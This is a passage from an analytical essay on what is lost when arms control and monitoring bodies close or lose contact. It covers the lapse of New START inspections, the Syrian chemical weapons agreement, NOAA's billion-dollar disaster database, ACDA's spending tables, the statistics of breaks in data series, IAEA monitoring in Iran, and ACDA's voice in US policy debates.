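In March 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to stop inspections because of the coronavirus, at first only until 1 May. The pause continued past that date, and they spent about a year discussing how to resume safely, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors from June 2022, according to the U.S. State Department (2023), but by then Russia had invaded Ukraine. In August Russia refused an American inspection, saying its own inspectors lacked equal access. It then called off a November meeting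 of the commission that oversaw the treaty, the Arms Control Association reported. The commission had last met in October 2021, according to Defense News' *US accuses Russia of endangering nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and Russia stopped sending data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

| What ended | When | Months without it by December 2026 |
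|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | March 2020 | 81 |
| Meetings of the treaty's commission | October 2021 | 62 |
| Russian data and notifications | February 2023 | 46 |
| Legally binding limits | February 2026 | 10 |

Abolishing an agency did not cause this break. ACDA had closed more than ten years before the two presidents signed New START, and the State Department had a bureau for arms control and verification throughout. Putin's conditions for resuming were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and bring French and British nuclear forces into the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. An independent arms control agency in Washington could not have met either condition. The case is useful here only because it shows what happens once contact has stopped, whatever the reason.

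One consequence is that the United States knows less about Russian warheads. Satellite images show missile silos and submarines, but not how many warheads each missile carries. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But the department thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly at times, so it could not say whether Russia had complied. It acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

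The pause was also harder to end than to begin, because inspections had continued by default until March 2020, but restarting them required both sides to agree. This gave Russia an easy opportunity to refuse. If inspections had resumed in 2021, the United States might have had another year or more of them before Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, when they would probably have stopped anyway.

### Contacts since the treaty expired

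In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the offer did not include verification. President Trump called it a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty instead. American and Russian representatives reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi around the time the treaty expired, though only the Russian side confirmed this. Russia's foreign minister said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did.

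Little happened for the next nine months. In August Russia and the United States still had no dialogue on the subject, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks were overdue and would require "very lengthy, painstaking expert negotiations", as AsiaOne's *Kremlin says Russia-US arms control talks should have resumed 'yesterday'* (2026) reported.

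On 19 November, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It gave no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that it did not set ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China's foreign minister said the three countries would stay in contact at working level.

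The officials who take part will have few recent contacts to build on. The United States held three meetings with Russia on strategic stability under President Biden, then broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its last formal meeting with China on nuclear arms control was in November 2023. China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Chinese and American officials did meet quietly on the sidelines of other gatherings in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

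The previous break in inspections gives some idea of how long rebuilding might take. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty expired in December 2009, and inspections under New START began 16 months later, in April 2011, about two years after negotiations started. Conditions were favourable: both presidents wanted a treaty, negotiators could adapt an existing text, and both countries had people who had inspected the other's bases within the past few years. By December 2026, neither country had inspected the other's bases for almost seven years. Two years from when both governments decide they want inspections therefore looks like the minimum for restoring them.

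### Syria's chemical weapons

A sceptic might say that governments cooperate when it suits them, whatever they think of each other, so a new agency need not worry about trust and only has to wait until interests align.

Events in Syria in 2013 support this quite well. On 21 August a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb the Syrian government. Russia, Syria's ally, wanted to prevent the bombing. The United States and Russia had been blocking each other over Syria in the Security Council for two years, yet on 14 September they agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October. By the end of the month they had confirmed that Syria had disabled its declared production equipment, and the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014.

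An agreement was reached 24 days after the attack, and inspectors entered the country 17 days later. UNMOVIC, by comparison, needed 8.5 months just to prepare a small team.

Russia and the United States could use an existing inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which had been working under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Its inspectors had spent years watching the two countries destroy their stockpiles, so both governments knew how it worked and had trusted it inside their own facilities. Once Syria joined the convention, the organisation could apply its usual rules for declaring and inspecting weapons, the advantage Holum had pointed out.

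The sceptic therefore seems to be right that interests matter more than trust in determining when cooperation starts. Iraq kept out a carefully redesigned inspectorate for two years, then admitted it within months once refusal risked an invasion. Russia stopped inspections that had run smoothly for nine years when the war in Ukraine changed its interests. Trust matters more for how quickly work can begin once a government decides to cooperate. If the United States and Russia had first had to agree on who would inspect Syria, who would employ the inspectors and who could see their findings, they would have faced the questions raised by the UNSCOM scandal, which had taken the Security Council most of 1999 to answer.

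Shared interests also didn't make Syria honest about its chemical weapons. Syria gave up most of what it declared, and the organisation's inspectors then spent years trying to find out what it had not declared. The organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017, more than two years after the declared stockpile was gone.

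## Long data series

Data series differ from everything else an agency can lose because a measurement that nobody made at the time often cannot be made later at any price. If Russia let American inspectors back into its missile bases tomorrow, they could count the warheads there now but not the ones that were there in 2024. By contrast, a government can vote a new budget, rehire retired specialists or open a sealed archive.

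A data series consists of measurements of the same thing, made the same way, over many years. A new agency may be able to restart one within weeks of receiving funding. That would restore its capacity to collect the data, but the record would still lack the measurements missed during the interruption.

A missile test happens once, and only equipment that is already in position can record it. In 2004 the State Department's verification bureau had $800,000 to preserve endangered monitoring systems and develop new ones. Some of the department's money had helped set up an office to replace Cobra Judy, a ship-borne radar that collected data on missile launches. Congress had created a special fund for this kind of work but had put nothing in it. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Report of Inspection, Bureau of Verification and Compliance* (2004) questioned the spending, since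 the department could contribute only marginally to such expensive hardware. The report may well be right about who should pay, but someone has to fund the equipment before a launch for it to collect the data.

How much a break in a data series matters depends on what else recorded the missing events. When the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) stopped adding up the cost of disasters in 2025, others still had records of the losses, so a non-profit group could continue the estimates. At an ozone station in Peru, the readings jumped in 1982 for unknown reasons. Scientists can still use them, but with a wider margin of error. In Iran, inspectors have been unable to check the country's highly enriched uranium since June 2025, and they may never learn everything that happened to it in that time.

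### The disaster database that left the government

NOAA's database listed every American storm, flood, drought or fire since 1980 that had caused at least $1 billion in damage. In *Billion Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* (2025), a notice dated 8 May, NOAA said the database would end with the year 2024 but the old reports and data would stay available. A spokesperson attributed the decision to "evolving priorities, statutory mandates, and staffing changes", ESG Dive reported. Local governments had used the figures to plan budgets and apply for federal aid.

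The database's lead scientist, Adam Smith, left the government amid the cuts at NOAA. Climate Central, a non-profit climate research group, hired him and announced in *Billion-Dollar Disaster dataset returns* (2025) that it had relaunched the database on 22 October, five and a half months after NOAA's notice. Smith brought the data and effectively the same method, according to the broadcaster KION. He told Good Morning America that Climate Central had replicated all the original data sources and partnerships.

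The series therefore has no hole. For 2025 it shows $115 billion in damage and at least 276 deaths, according to The Pulse of NH's *The US experienced nearly two dozen billion-dollar weather and climate disasters*. Only 2023 and 2024 had more billion-dollar disasters. Users can still compare recent years with much older ones, which is the main reason to have a long series. By Climate Central's figures, the average yearly cost, adjusted for inflation, rose from $22.6 billion in the 1980s to $153.2 billion in 2020 to 2024. (Some of the rise comes from building more homes in places that flood or burn.)

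This outcome was close to the best possible, and it depended partly on luck. NOAA left its archive open, and the person who knew the method best was available and wanted to continue. A new team working from the published method might have made different choices, for example about how to estimate uninsured losses, and nobody could have been sure whether a change in the totals came from the weather or from those choices.

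The database was also unusually easy to rescue because NOAA had compiled it by collecting and adjusting figures for losses that other organisations had already measured. A non-profit group of this kind could not have taken over NOAA's satellites in five months, and if the satellites had stopped, no one could have recovered the missing observations from another organisation's files.

### ACDA's tables of military spending

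From the 1960s, ACDA published its own tables of each country's military spending, troop numbers, and arms purchases and sales. The series took its final title with U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *World military expenditures and arms transfers* (1976), which covered 1965 to 1974. Congress began requiring the report by law in 1994, according to Counsel Stack's *22 U.S.C. § 2593b*. The law set a deadline of 31 December each year, according to Justia's *Public annual report on world military expenditures and arms transfers* (2019).

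The series at first survived the 1999 merger intact. ACDA had produced 26 editions. The State Department's *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers 1998* (2000), the 27th, covered 172 countries, the same number as ACDA's 25th. The editor's printed e-mail address still ended in "acda.gov" a year after ACDA had closed.

The delays came later.

| Edition | Publisher | Years covered | Released | Delay after the last year covered |
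|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | ACDA | 1985–1995 | 1997 | 1 to 2 years |
| 27th | State Department | 1987–1997 | April 2000 | 2.3 years |
| "2005" | State Department | 1995–2005 | About January 2012 | 6 years |
| 38th and last | State Department | 2009–2019 | December 2021 | 2 years |

After April 2000 the department published 11 more editions in almost 22 years, about half as many as the law required. The details of the 25th edition come from *Arms Control*, a government bookstore's list. The date of the "2005" edition is based on a news story, *S Asia spent FIFTY per cent more in last 10 years* (Jha, 2012), which treated the edition as new.

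A 2004 inspection by the State Department's Office of Inspector General suggests why. The office that prepared the tables also had to judge whether countries were complying with the treaties on chemical, biological and conventional weapons. Its staff had been flying to Libya since December 2003 to help dismantle the country's weapons programmes, and they were close to burnout. The bureau's most important publication, its yearly report to Congress on treaty compliance, was "woefully behind schedule". The inspectors didn't say that the spending tables were late too, but an office under that strain is unlikely to have put them first. ACDA also had busy years, though, and still produced 26 editions.

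The delays did little damage to the data. Each edition covered about a decade, so later editions filled in the years that the department had been slow to publish, apparently without leaving any out. This was possible because governments keep records of their budgets, so a budget for 2001 can still be consulted in 2010.

Congress repealed the duty to publish in December 2021, as part of that year's defence bill. The State Department had just posted the last edition, and the following August it announced the end of the series in *Department of State Announces Publication of 38th and Final Edition* (2022). The old editions remained online. Responsible Statecraft's *Where are our weapons going?* (2022) found no clear reason for the repeal. It quoted an arms control expert who said the report had once been the world's model of transparency, but also noted complaints that the report overcounted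 military sales. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw no need to worry that arms sales would now become more secret, although it regretted losing one more source.

Two institutes outside government still measure most of this. SIPRI publishes yearly estimates of military spending and arms transfers, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London covers spending and armed forces in *The Military Balance*. The Congressional Research Service once compared the London institute's spending figures with the State Department's and warned that such figures often don't match. Extending the State Department's series past 2019 with either institute's numbers will therefore probably introduce a jump. But the institutes and the department covered the same countries for many years, so a careful user can measure the usual difference and correct for it.

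These compilers all depend heavily on what governments disclose. The number of states that reported their military spending to the United Nations fell from 81 in 2002 to 49 in 2012, according to SIPRI, and none of the 14 states in the Middle East reported in 2012. The State Department's 2000 edition marked its figures for China, Russia, Iran, Iraq and North Korea as very rough estimates. An outside institute can replace the department's compilers, but it too can do little when a government keeps its budget secret.

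A data series can also lose most of its value while it is still being published. The United States publishes a yearly account of weapons that American manufacturers sell directly to foreign customers. It used to run to hundreds of pages, with enough detail to show that Colombia received 325 non-automatic firearms worth $1,869,129 in 2008. Responsible Statecraft found that the 2021 edition was the length of a pamphlet. That edition lumped Colombia's purchases together as about 3,247 guns or gun-related items worth $789,953, which nobody can compare with the 2008 figure. The government presumably still has the export licences, so a later administration could publish the detail.

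### What a jump in the data costs

The cost of a change in method can be calculated. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked it out for environmental measurements such as ozone and ultraviolet light, but their results apply to any series with a steady trend and random noise around it. They began with a series that has no breaks. The number of years of monthly data needed to detect its trend is approximately:

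n = (3.3 × (s / w) × √((1 + f) / (1 − f)))^(2/3)

Here s is the standard deviation of the monthly noise, w is the trend per year, and f is the correlation between one month's noise and the next month's. The correlation matters because it can produce a run of high months that looks like the start of a trend.

The number 3.3 comes from two requirements. An estimated trend has to be at least twice its standard error to count as real at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For the data to have a 90 percent chance of passing that test, the true trend has to be about 3.3 standard errors. The power of 2/3 appears because the standard error is inversely proportional to n^(3/2), where n is the length of the series.

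If s is 1, w is 0.1 and f is 0.3, the series must be 12.6 years long, which is (3.3 × 10 × √(1.3/0.7))^(2/3). With no correlation between months (f = 0), 10.3 years would be enough.

Now suppose that the agency replaces its instrument partway through, and the new one reads higher or lower than the old one by an unknown amount. The analyst has to estimate the size of the jump from the same data as the trend. If p is the share of the data collected before the change, the number of years needed rises by a factor of about:

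1 / (1 − 3p(1 − p))^(1/3)

| Share of data before the jump | Factor | Years needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1.00 | 12.6 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 14.0 |
| 25% or 75% | 1.32 | 16.7 |
| 50% | 1.59 | 20.1 |

A jump halfway through the series is the worst case. Much of the evidence for a trend is the difference between the earlier and later halves, and the analyst can no longer use that difference because the new instrument may have caused it. Weatherhead and colleagues also calculated the factor without the approximation and got 1.55 to 1.59 at moderate correlations, so "about 20 years" is accurate enough.

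Ignoring the jump is worse than estimating it. When the noise is uncorrelated, a jump halfway through adds a false trend of about 1.5 times the jump divided by the length of the series in years. In a 12.6-year series, a jump of 1, no larger than the ordinary monthly noise, would add 0.12 a year, which is more than the example's real trend of 0.1.

The paper includes three real series that seem to contain jumps, though nobody knows what caused them.

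| Series | Yearly trend if the jump is ignored | Yearly trend if the jump is estimated | Years needed without a jump | Years needed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone at Huancayo, Peru | −1.07 Dobson units | −0.04 | 8 | 12 |
| High-altitude temperature at Hao, French Polynesia | −0.164 °C | −0.001 °C | 23 | 29 |
| Ultraviolet light at Albuquerque, New Mexico | −0.85% | +0.10% | 13 | 18 |

An analyst who ignored the jumps would have reported a clear decline at all three places, since each estimate in the first column is more than three times its standard error. Once the model allows for a jump, all three declines disappear. The data are still usable, but getting an answer from them takes about five years longer. The jumps also may not have been errors, because a sudden real change in the atmosphere would look the same.

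Missing years alone harm a trend estimate much less than a change of method does. If the noise is uncorrelated, losing the middle fraction g of a series removes only g³ of the information about its slope. A four-year gap in the middle of a 20-year series is a fifth of its length, so it removes 0.8 percent. An agency that closed for four years and reopened with the same instruments, calibrated as before, could estimate its old trends almost as precisely as if it had never closed. In practice, a new agency will probably change the method by buying new instruments and hiring people who use them differently.

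This reassuring result applies only to slow, steady changes. The gap removes all the data needed to tell whether a particular event happened during those four years.

### Running the old and new instruments together

To avoid an unknown jump in the series, an agency normally runs the old and new instruments side by side for a while before retiring the old one. If the new instrument reads 0.4 higher on average, the agency subtracts 0.4 from that instrument's later readings to keep a single series.

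Even an imperfect correction helps. In one example from Weatherhead and colleagues, with ten years of data, a correlation of 0.5 and a jump halfway through, the jump makes the standard error of the trend 1.8 times as large as it would otherwise be. This factor falls to 1.2 if comparison measurements fix the size of the jump to within a third of the random part of the monthly noise, but only to 1.6 if they fix it to within the whole of that random part.

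A rough calculation gives the length of overlap required. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so averaging nine independent monthly comparisons cuts it to a third of the error of a single comparison. Nine months would therefore be enough if the difference between the two instruments varied as much from month to month as the random part of the series. It usually ought to vary less, since both instruments measure the same sky, so a few months might be enough to avoid the delay of up to seven years in the earlier example.

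The old and new instruments have to run at the same time, so someone has to arrange the overlap before the agency closes, when its staff are looking for other jobs and the government is trying to save money. A successor can sometimes create an overlap afterwards by applying its new method to old material, but only if someone kept that material. Examples include stored air samples and, now that published US evaluations of AI models have halted, older models kept by their developers.

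### Continuity of knowledge in Iran

Nuclear inspectors and climate scientists need unbroken records for different reasons. Inspectors need theirs to check whether any material has gone missing, which they can't determine from a long-run average.

IAEA inspectors begin by measuring a country's nuclear material. They then put seals on the containers and cameras in the rooms where the material is stored. At the next visit they check the seals and the recordings. If these show that nobody has touched the material, the earlier measurement still holds and the inspectors don't have to repeat it. This is called continuity of knowledge. When material does move, the inspectors update a simple account:

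expected stock = last verified stock + additions − removals

Inspectors compare the stock of material they expect with what they find. If they cannot track the material for a while, they no longer have reliable figures for additions and removals for that period, and later measurements cannot directly supply those figures.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. Before the attacks, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs, though this doesn't mean Iran has any. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).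 By mid-November 2026, they had missed about 17 monthly checks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

Inspectors could recover some of the missing knowledge if they returned. Finding all 440.9 kilograms at the expected enrichment would settle most of the questions about that stock. If they found only 395 kilograms, the missing 46 would be roughly enough for one bomb, by Grossi's estimate. The material might be under rubble, or Iran might have diluted it or moved it elsewhere. Inspectors could take samples, read Iranian records and question staff, but they might never be able to rule out that Iran had moved it.

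A new enrichment plant at Isfahan is a harder case because inspectors have no earlier measurements to compare against. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in June 2025, but inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the strikes began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

Iran and the Western powers disagree about who is to blame. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the stock for a year and a half, and accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this blamed the victim instead of the aggressor, according to Iranian state television's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026). Iran holds that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president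 threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. The threat is credible, since a second war began on 28 February 2026 and nuclear facilities were among the targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran has also asked the IAEA to protect its confidential information, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. Iraq had much the same worry about UNSCOM.

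Najafi has a point about how the monitoring broke down, but the uranium is unaccounted for regardless of who was at fault. The break also had nothing to do with abolishing an agency, since the IAEA kept its budget, staff and legal mandate throughout. The IAEA says it could resume work in Iran at short notice, so rebuilding inspections would take little time. Nearly all of the gap so far is due to political delay.

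In its November report, the IAEA asked Iran to consider "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return. Even a limited visit to measure and seal whatever uranium is accessible would give inspectors a new baseline for that part of the stock. They would still have to work out what happened between June 2025 and the visit, but that gap would stop growing.

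## A standing seat in policy debates

A president can give an official a seat in policy debates by signing a directive, whereas missing measurements may be impossible to recover. The next president can remove the seat just as quickly. ACDA had such a seat from 1961 to 1999, and its leaders fought hard to keep it within the State Department. They formally won most of what they wanted, but it made little difference after 2001.

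### How a seat works

The US government settles national security policy through the interagency process, a series of meetings at increasingly senior levels. Officials of roughly assistant secretary rank work out the options, which then go to a committee of deputy secretaries, to the cabinet secretaries in the Principals Committee, and finally to the National Security Council (NSC), which the president chairs. Each group sees mainly what the group below passes up, so an option dropped early rarely reaches the president.

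The White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), which sets President Trump's rules for these meetings, shows what a seat can include. The national security adviser decides who attends. Some attendees can vote, while others, such as the CIA director, can only advise. Voting members can propose agenda items, but the national security adviser can leave those items off. The Principals Committee reaches consensus only if every voting member backs the same option or abstains, and a single formal dissent sends the issue to the NSC.

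An official who stands alone in the Principals Committee will probably lose. A vote there is therefore useful mainly because it lets the president know that someone disagreed.

The 2025 rules give the under secretary of state for arms control no regular place. The adviser can invite any senior official, but the secretary or deputy secretary normally speaks for the State Department. An arms control official who disagrees with the secretary has to win the argument inside the department first.

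### What ACDA did with its access

The law made ACDA's director the principal adviser on arms control to both the President and the Secretary of State. As head of a separate agency, the director could also present a separate position in meetings. Graham, acting director in 1993, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that he twice cast a separate vote at the NSC that year on extending a moratorium on nuclear tests.

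ACDA's independence probably helped it overcome resistance from parts of the State Department to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the example its defenders usually cite. But the agency also had a sympathetic secretary of state, Dean Rusk. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby recalls that the department's European bureau and policy planners were preoccupied with the shared NATO nuclear force. Rusk, however, was personally pursuing a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons, and Goodby, who worked on the test ban at ACDA, thinks Rusk's interest ultimately led to the treaty.

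Pakistan is a clearer case. For several years up to the early 1990s, the United States could sell Pakistan military equipment, including fighter-bombers, only if the president certified that Pakistan had no nuclear weapon. The law required separate recommendations from ACDA, State and Defense. By Graham's account, State and Defense recommended certification every year during the war in Afghanistan, and ACDA opposed it every year. Presidents sided with State and Defense until the war ended, when George H. W. Bush followed ACDA's recommendation and did not certify.

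Graham fairly points out that the president received that option every year, but a law requiring three written recommendations contributed as much to this as a seat at a meeting did. The dissent also had no effect while the United States had a strong reason to ignore it.

ACDA's work on nuclear testing followed a similar pattern. In 1962 it drafted a treaty banning all but underground tests. The Soviet Union rejected the text at once, but when Soviet policy changed the following summer, negotiators used it to reach an agreement in ten days. Goodby thinks the treaty would otherwise have been delayed until President Kennedy's expected second term. Early in the Clinton administration, the State Department settled on a compromise that would have allowed a few small tests a year. According to Wulf, ACDA held out for a complete ban until the Energy Department's new leaders agreed.

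These witnesses all worked at ACDA and may overrate it. But in all their accounts, a separate voice was most useful for keeping an unpopular option available until circumstances changed.

Access to the president did not guarantee influence. According to White House logs, Gerard Smith, ACDA's director from 1969 to 1973, had 46 private meetings with President Nixon, about one a month. Meanwhile, the national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, was conducting secret diplomacy with Moscow. Krepon writes in *ACDA* that Smith did not know about it, even though he was the chief negotiator. Neither did the Secretary of State, who had a much bigger department.

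### The merger compromise

When the White House told ACDA in December 1996 that its independence had to end, ACDA's leaders tried to preserve this voice inside the State Department. They started from a bill the Senate had considered in 1961, which would have put an independent arms control agency within the department. They had some leverage because the paper going to President Clinton would still include the option of keeping ACDA separate, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright wanted to send him an agreed recommendation.

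The table shows the main terms, most of them from Graham's account.

| ACDA's aim | What it obtained | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standing with the president | A dual title: under secretary, and senior adviser to the President and the Secretary | The under secretary still worked for the Secretary |
| A separate seat | Invitations to NSC, Principals and Deputies meetings on arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament | The president could decide otherwise |
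| Direct access to the president | Memoranda that the Secretary had to forward | The Secretary could attach a reply |
| Leadership of the working groups | The State Department would chair the non-proliferation group | The NSC kept the arms control group, though State could call a meeting |
| A separate legal office | An associate legal adviser for arms control | The lawyer belonged to State's legal office |

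The right to reach the president was the last point settled. Holum recalls that the State Department's negotiators found the idea "shocking, if not laughable", since no other subordinate of the Secretary had such a right. Holum raised it with Albright in the car on the way to a Principals Committee meeting, where the two took opposite sides. On the way back, Albright said this had worked well and agreed to the plan.

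The Secretary had to forward the under secretary's memoranda to the president, and so could not block a disagreement. The Secretary could also add comments, which let the president see both sides together. But the under secretary had to be willing to write a memorandum. Graham later said it "defies human nature" to expect someone who works for the Secretary to vote against the Secretary.

President Clinton announced the merger plan on 18 April 1997. ACDA then asked for a formal directive, because it wanted the terms to bind later administrations too. The White House asked why the announcement wasn't enough, and the two sides argued for a long time. Clinton issued Presidential Decision Directive 65 on 23 June 1998. It said the under secretary "shall be invited" to the relevant meetings, but according to the summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Foreign Affairs Reorganization*,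 this was at the president's discretion.

Congress put some of this into law. Wulf told the Senate that the merger legislation made it possible for the under secretary to have an independent voice at the NSC. But it weakened ACDA's position elsewhere. Notes in the U.S. Code show that it replaced "Director" with "Secretary of State" in one section of the arms control statute and removed a requirement to involve ACDA's staff throughout the negotiation and implementation of every agreement.

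### How the rights fell out of use

The new arrangement operated for about 20 months under Clinton, with Holum as under secretary. Wulf thought it worked "sort of" well during that time but didn't work at all under the next president.

The rights only partly survived on paper, though people who describe the later decline often say they did. On 13 February 2001, 24 days after taking office, President George W. Bush signed the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council System* (2001). It replaced all earlier presidential guidance on organising the NSC, which by its terms included Clinton's directive. It also abolished posts titled senior adviser to the President and the Secretary of State, unless the Secretary chose to re-establish them. The national security adviser, rather than the State Department, would now choose who chaired the committee on proliferation.

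ACDA lost the terms it had spent more than a year obtaining because Bush was reorganising the whole system, as new presidents often do. The directive did not single out arms control.

The legislation and the job description remained. In October 2004 the State Department's *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security* still described John Bolton, then the under secretary, as senior adviser to the President, with the right to attend NSC meetings and communicate with the President through the Secretary. The department had used the same words in December 2000. Perhaps the Secretary had re-established the title, or perhaps nobody had updated the text. By January 2019 the opening of the department's description no longer mentioned the role.

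Graham understood that none of Bush's under secretaries had ever used their right to go to the President. Bolton hardly needed it. Semmel pointed to reports that Bolton had close ties to the Vice President's office, through which he could pass his views up informally. Bolton also openly disliked negotiated arms control, according to Holum, so he would have had little reason to go to the President to argue for it.

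The abolished agency's independent voice in policy debates didn't return under President Obama, even though he wanted arms control agreements. Obama appointed Gary Samore to coordinate non-proliferation policy from the White House. Holum approved of the choice but argued that a small White House office can't direct a department's staff or budget. In 2013 Ratz still considered it "virtually impossible" for the top arms control official to give the President a view that contradicted the Secretary of State's. A president who supports arms control may not restore a formal right to dissent, because an administration that agrees with its arms control officials may see little need for one.

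### The nuclear agreement with India

Holum's main example of the harm this did is the civil nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States negotiated with India from 2005 to 2007. India had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The State Department's non-proliferation experts argued that making an exception for a friendly country would make it harder to enforce the treaty against unfriendly ones. But the department wanted closer relations with India, and the experts lost the argument.

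Semmel's written statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs lists the India initiative among the subjects on which their bureau had a leading role in the department, so they were not simply shut out. But they had no way to continue the argument above the Secretary. The case therefore fits Holum's description of the problem quite well.

It is much weaker evidence that the result would have been different. Holum concedes that the agreement would almost certainly have passed anyway, but imagines that the United States might have obtained better terms, such as an Indian commitment to eliminate its nuclear weapons eventually. India would probably have resisted. Graham recalled that its prime minister had presented the bomb in 1998 as the mark of a big country. India might have accepted a promise as vague as the one the United States had made under the treaty,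 but that would have changed little in practice.

Also, an under secretary who supported the agreement would not have written to the President against it, even if the procedure allowed it. Pakistan's case suggests that a president with a strong strategic reason to go ahead can read ACDA's objection every year and still reject it.

Wulf argues that officials who decide one case at a time will usually find a good reason for an exception, and that these exceptions gradually weaken the rule. Someone whose only job is to defend the rule may lose each time but can at least point out the damage. This seems right, although nobody can measure how much weaker the treaty became because of India.

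### Why OTA's sponsors did not save it

OTA served Congress and took no part in the interagency process. Its place in debates depended on a board split evenly between the parties and on the committee chairs who asked for studies. This looks like good protection, because a change of majority could not give one party control of the board, and the chairs were among the most powerful members of Congress.

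But the board controlled OTA's policies, while the appropriations committees controlled its money. The board's twelve members were about 2 percent of Congress. Splitting the board evenly between the parties could protect OTA from capture by one side without giving either side a strong reason to fund it.

Committee chairs were a less stable source of support for OTA than they seemed. The right to request a study belonged to the post, so after the 1994 elections it passed to new Republican chairs, who had not commissioned the work in progress. These chairs had little time to learn whether they needed OTA. The agency worked slowly, so a large study requested in January 1995 might not have been finished until the middle of 1996, several months after OTA's money ran out.

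Some sponsors did try to protect OTA, including Amo Houghton, a Republican whose amendment would have moved most of its staff to the Congressional Research Service. But OTA had no equivalent of the ACDA director's right to escalate a disagreement, and committees could ignore its reports, or never request any, without breaking a rule.

### Whether the separate voice was worth keeping

ACDA had been losing influence long before the merger. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) described a decline of about 14 years. The most influential advisers on arms control under Reagan and Bush had worked at the State Department, which also employed most of the ambassadors who negotiated agreements. Foreign governments increasingly took important business elsewhere.

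Senator Orrin Hatch used this decline as an argument for abolition in *ACDA's Troubled Past and Future* (1994). He quoted the agency's own inspector general, who had found that cabinet secretaries and national security advisers took over once arms control became important presidential business. ACDA had, in a sense, lost control of the subject by succeeding in raising it. Hatch also noted that terrorism and human rights were complex too, yet neither had an independent agency to represent it in the interagency process.

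The comparison with human rights complicates the case for ACDA. Pressing a friendly government about its prisons also makes trouble for diplomats, so the conflict that justified ACDA isn't unique to weapons. Defenders' best reply is probably that mistakes about nuclear weapons can be far larger and harder to reverse. That supports giving arms control a strong voice, but it doesn't show that doing so requires an agency with a budget of about $61 million.

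The Stimson Center drew a different conclusion from the decline. It doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention would have been ready to sign without ACDA's prodding and expertise, and it thought other departments had poor records on non-proliferation. The two accounts suggest that ACDA had less influence on the major negotiations with Moscow, which presidents followed closely, than on subjects with fewer powerful supporters.

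The Heritage Foundation disliked ACDA's mandate to advocate arms control. In 1995 it also argued that existing treaties would take decades to carry out, leaving too little to negotiate to justify a separate agency. Yet it proposed two new bipartisan commissions, on verification and on non-proliferation, and wanted them free of the biases of executive agencies, so it apparently objected to ACDA's advocacy more than to its independence.

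Another paper, the Heritage Foundation's *The State Department and Arms Control*, had proposed moving some of the State Department's arms control work to ACDA to reduce State's influence. Krepon recalls that early in the Reagan years ACDA usually sided with Pentagon officials who opposed agreements, against the State Department, which helps explain the proposal. An independent seat in policy debates gives more influence to whoever holds it, including someone who wants fewer treaties.

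Semmel told the Senate that an agency with a seat at the table still "may not be heard" if the president and senior officials don't want to listen. Krepon, who worked at ACDA under President Carter, writes that the agency "never felt independent" even then, because it relied on the State Department's support and the President's guidance.

Wulf accepted that personalities matter but thought this was a poor reason to ignore structure, because structure affects how much good officials can do when they hold these posts. Wulf spent perhaps 10 percent of the working week keeping superiors informed at ACDA, compared with about 40 percent in a similar job at the State Department. A standing seat can't overcome a hostile president, but it can save a willing official a good deal of time and keep an argument under consideration while an administration is undecided.

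### What a rule can restore

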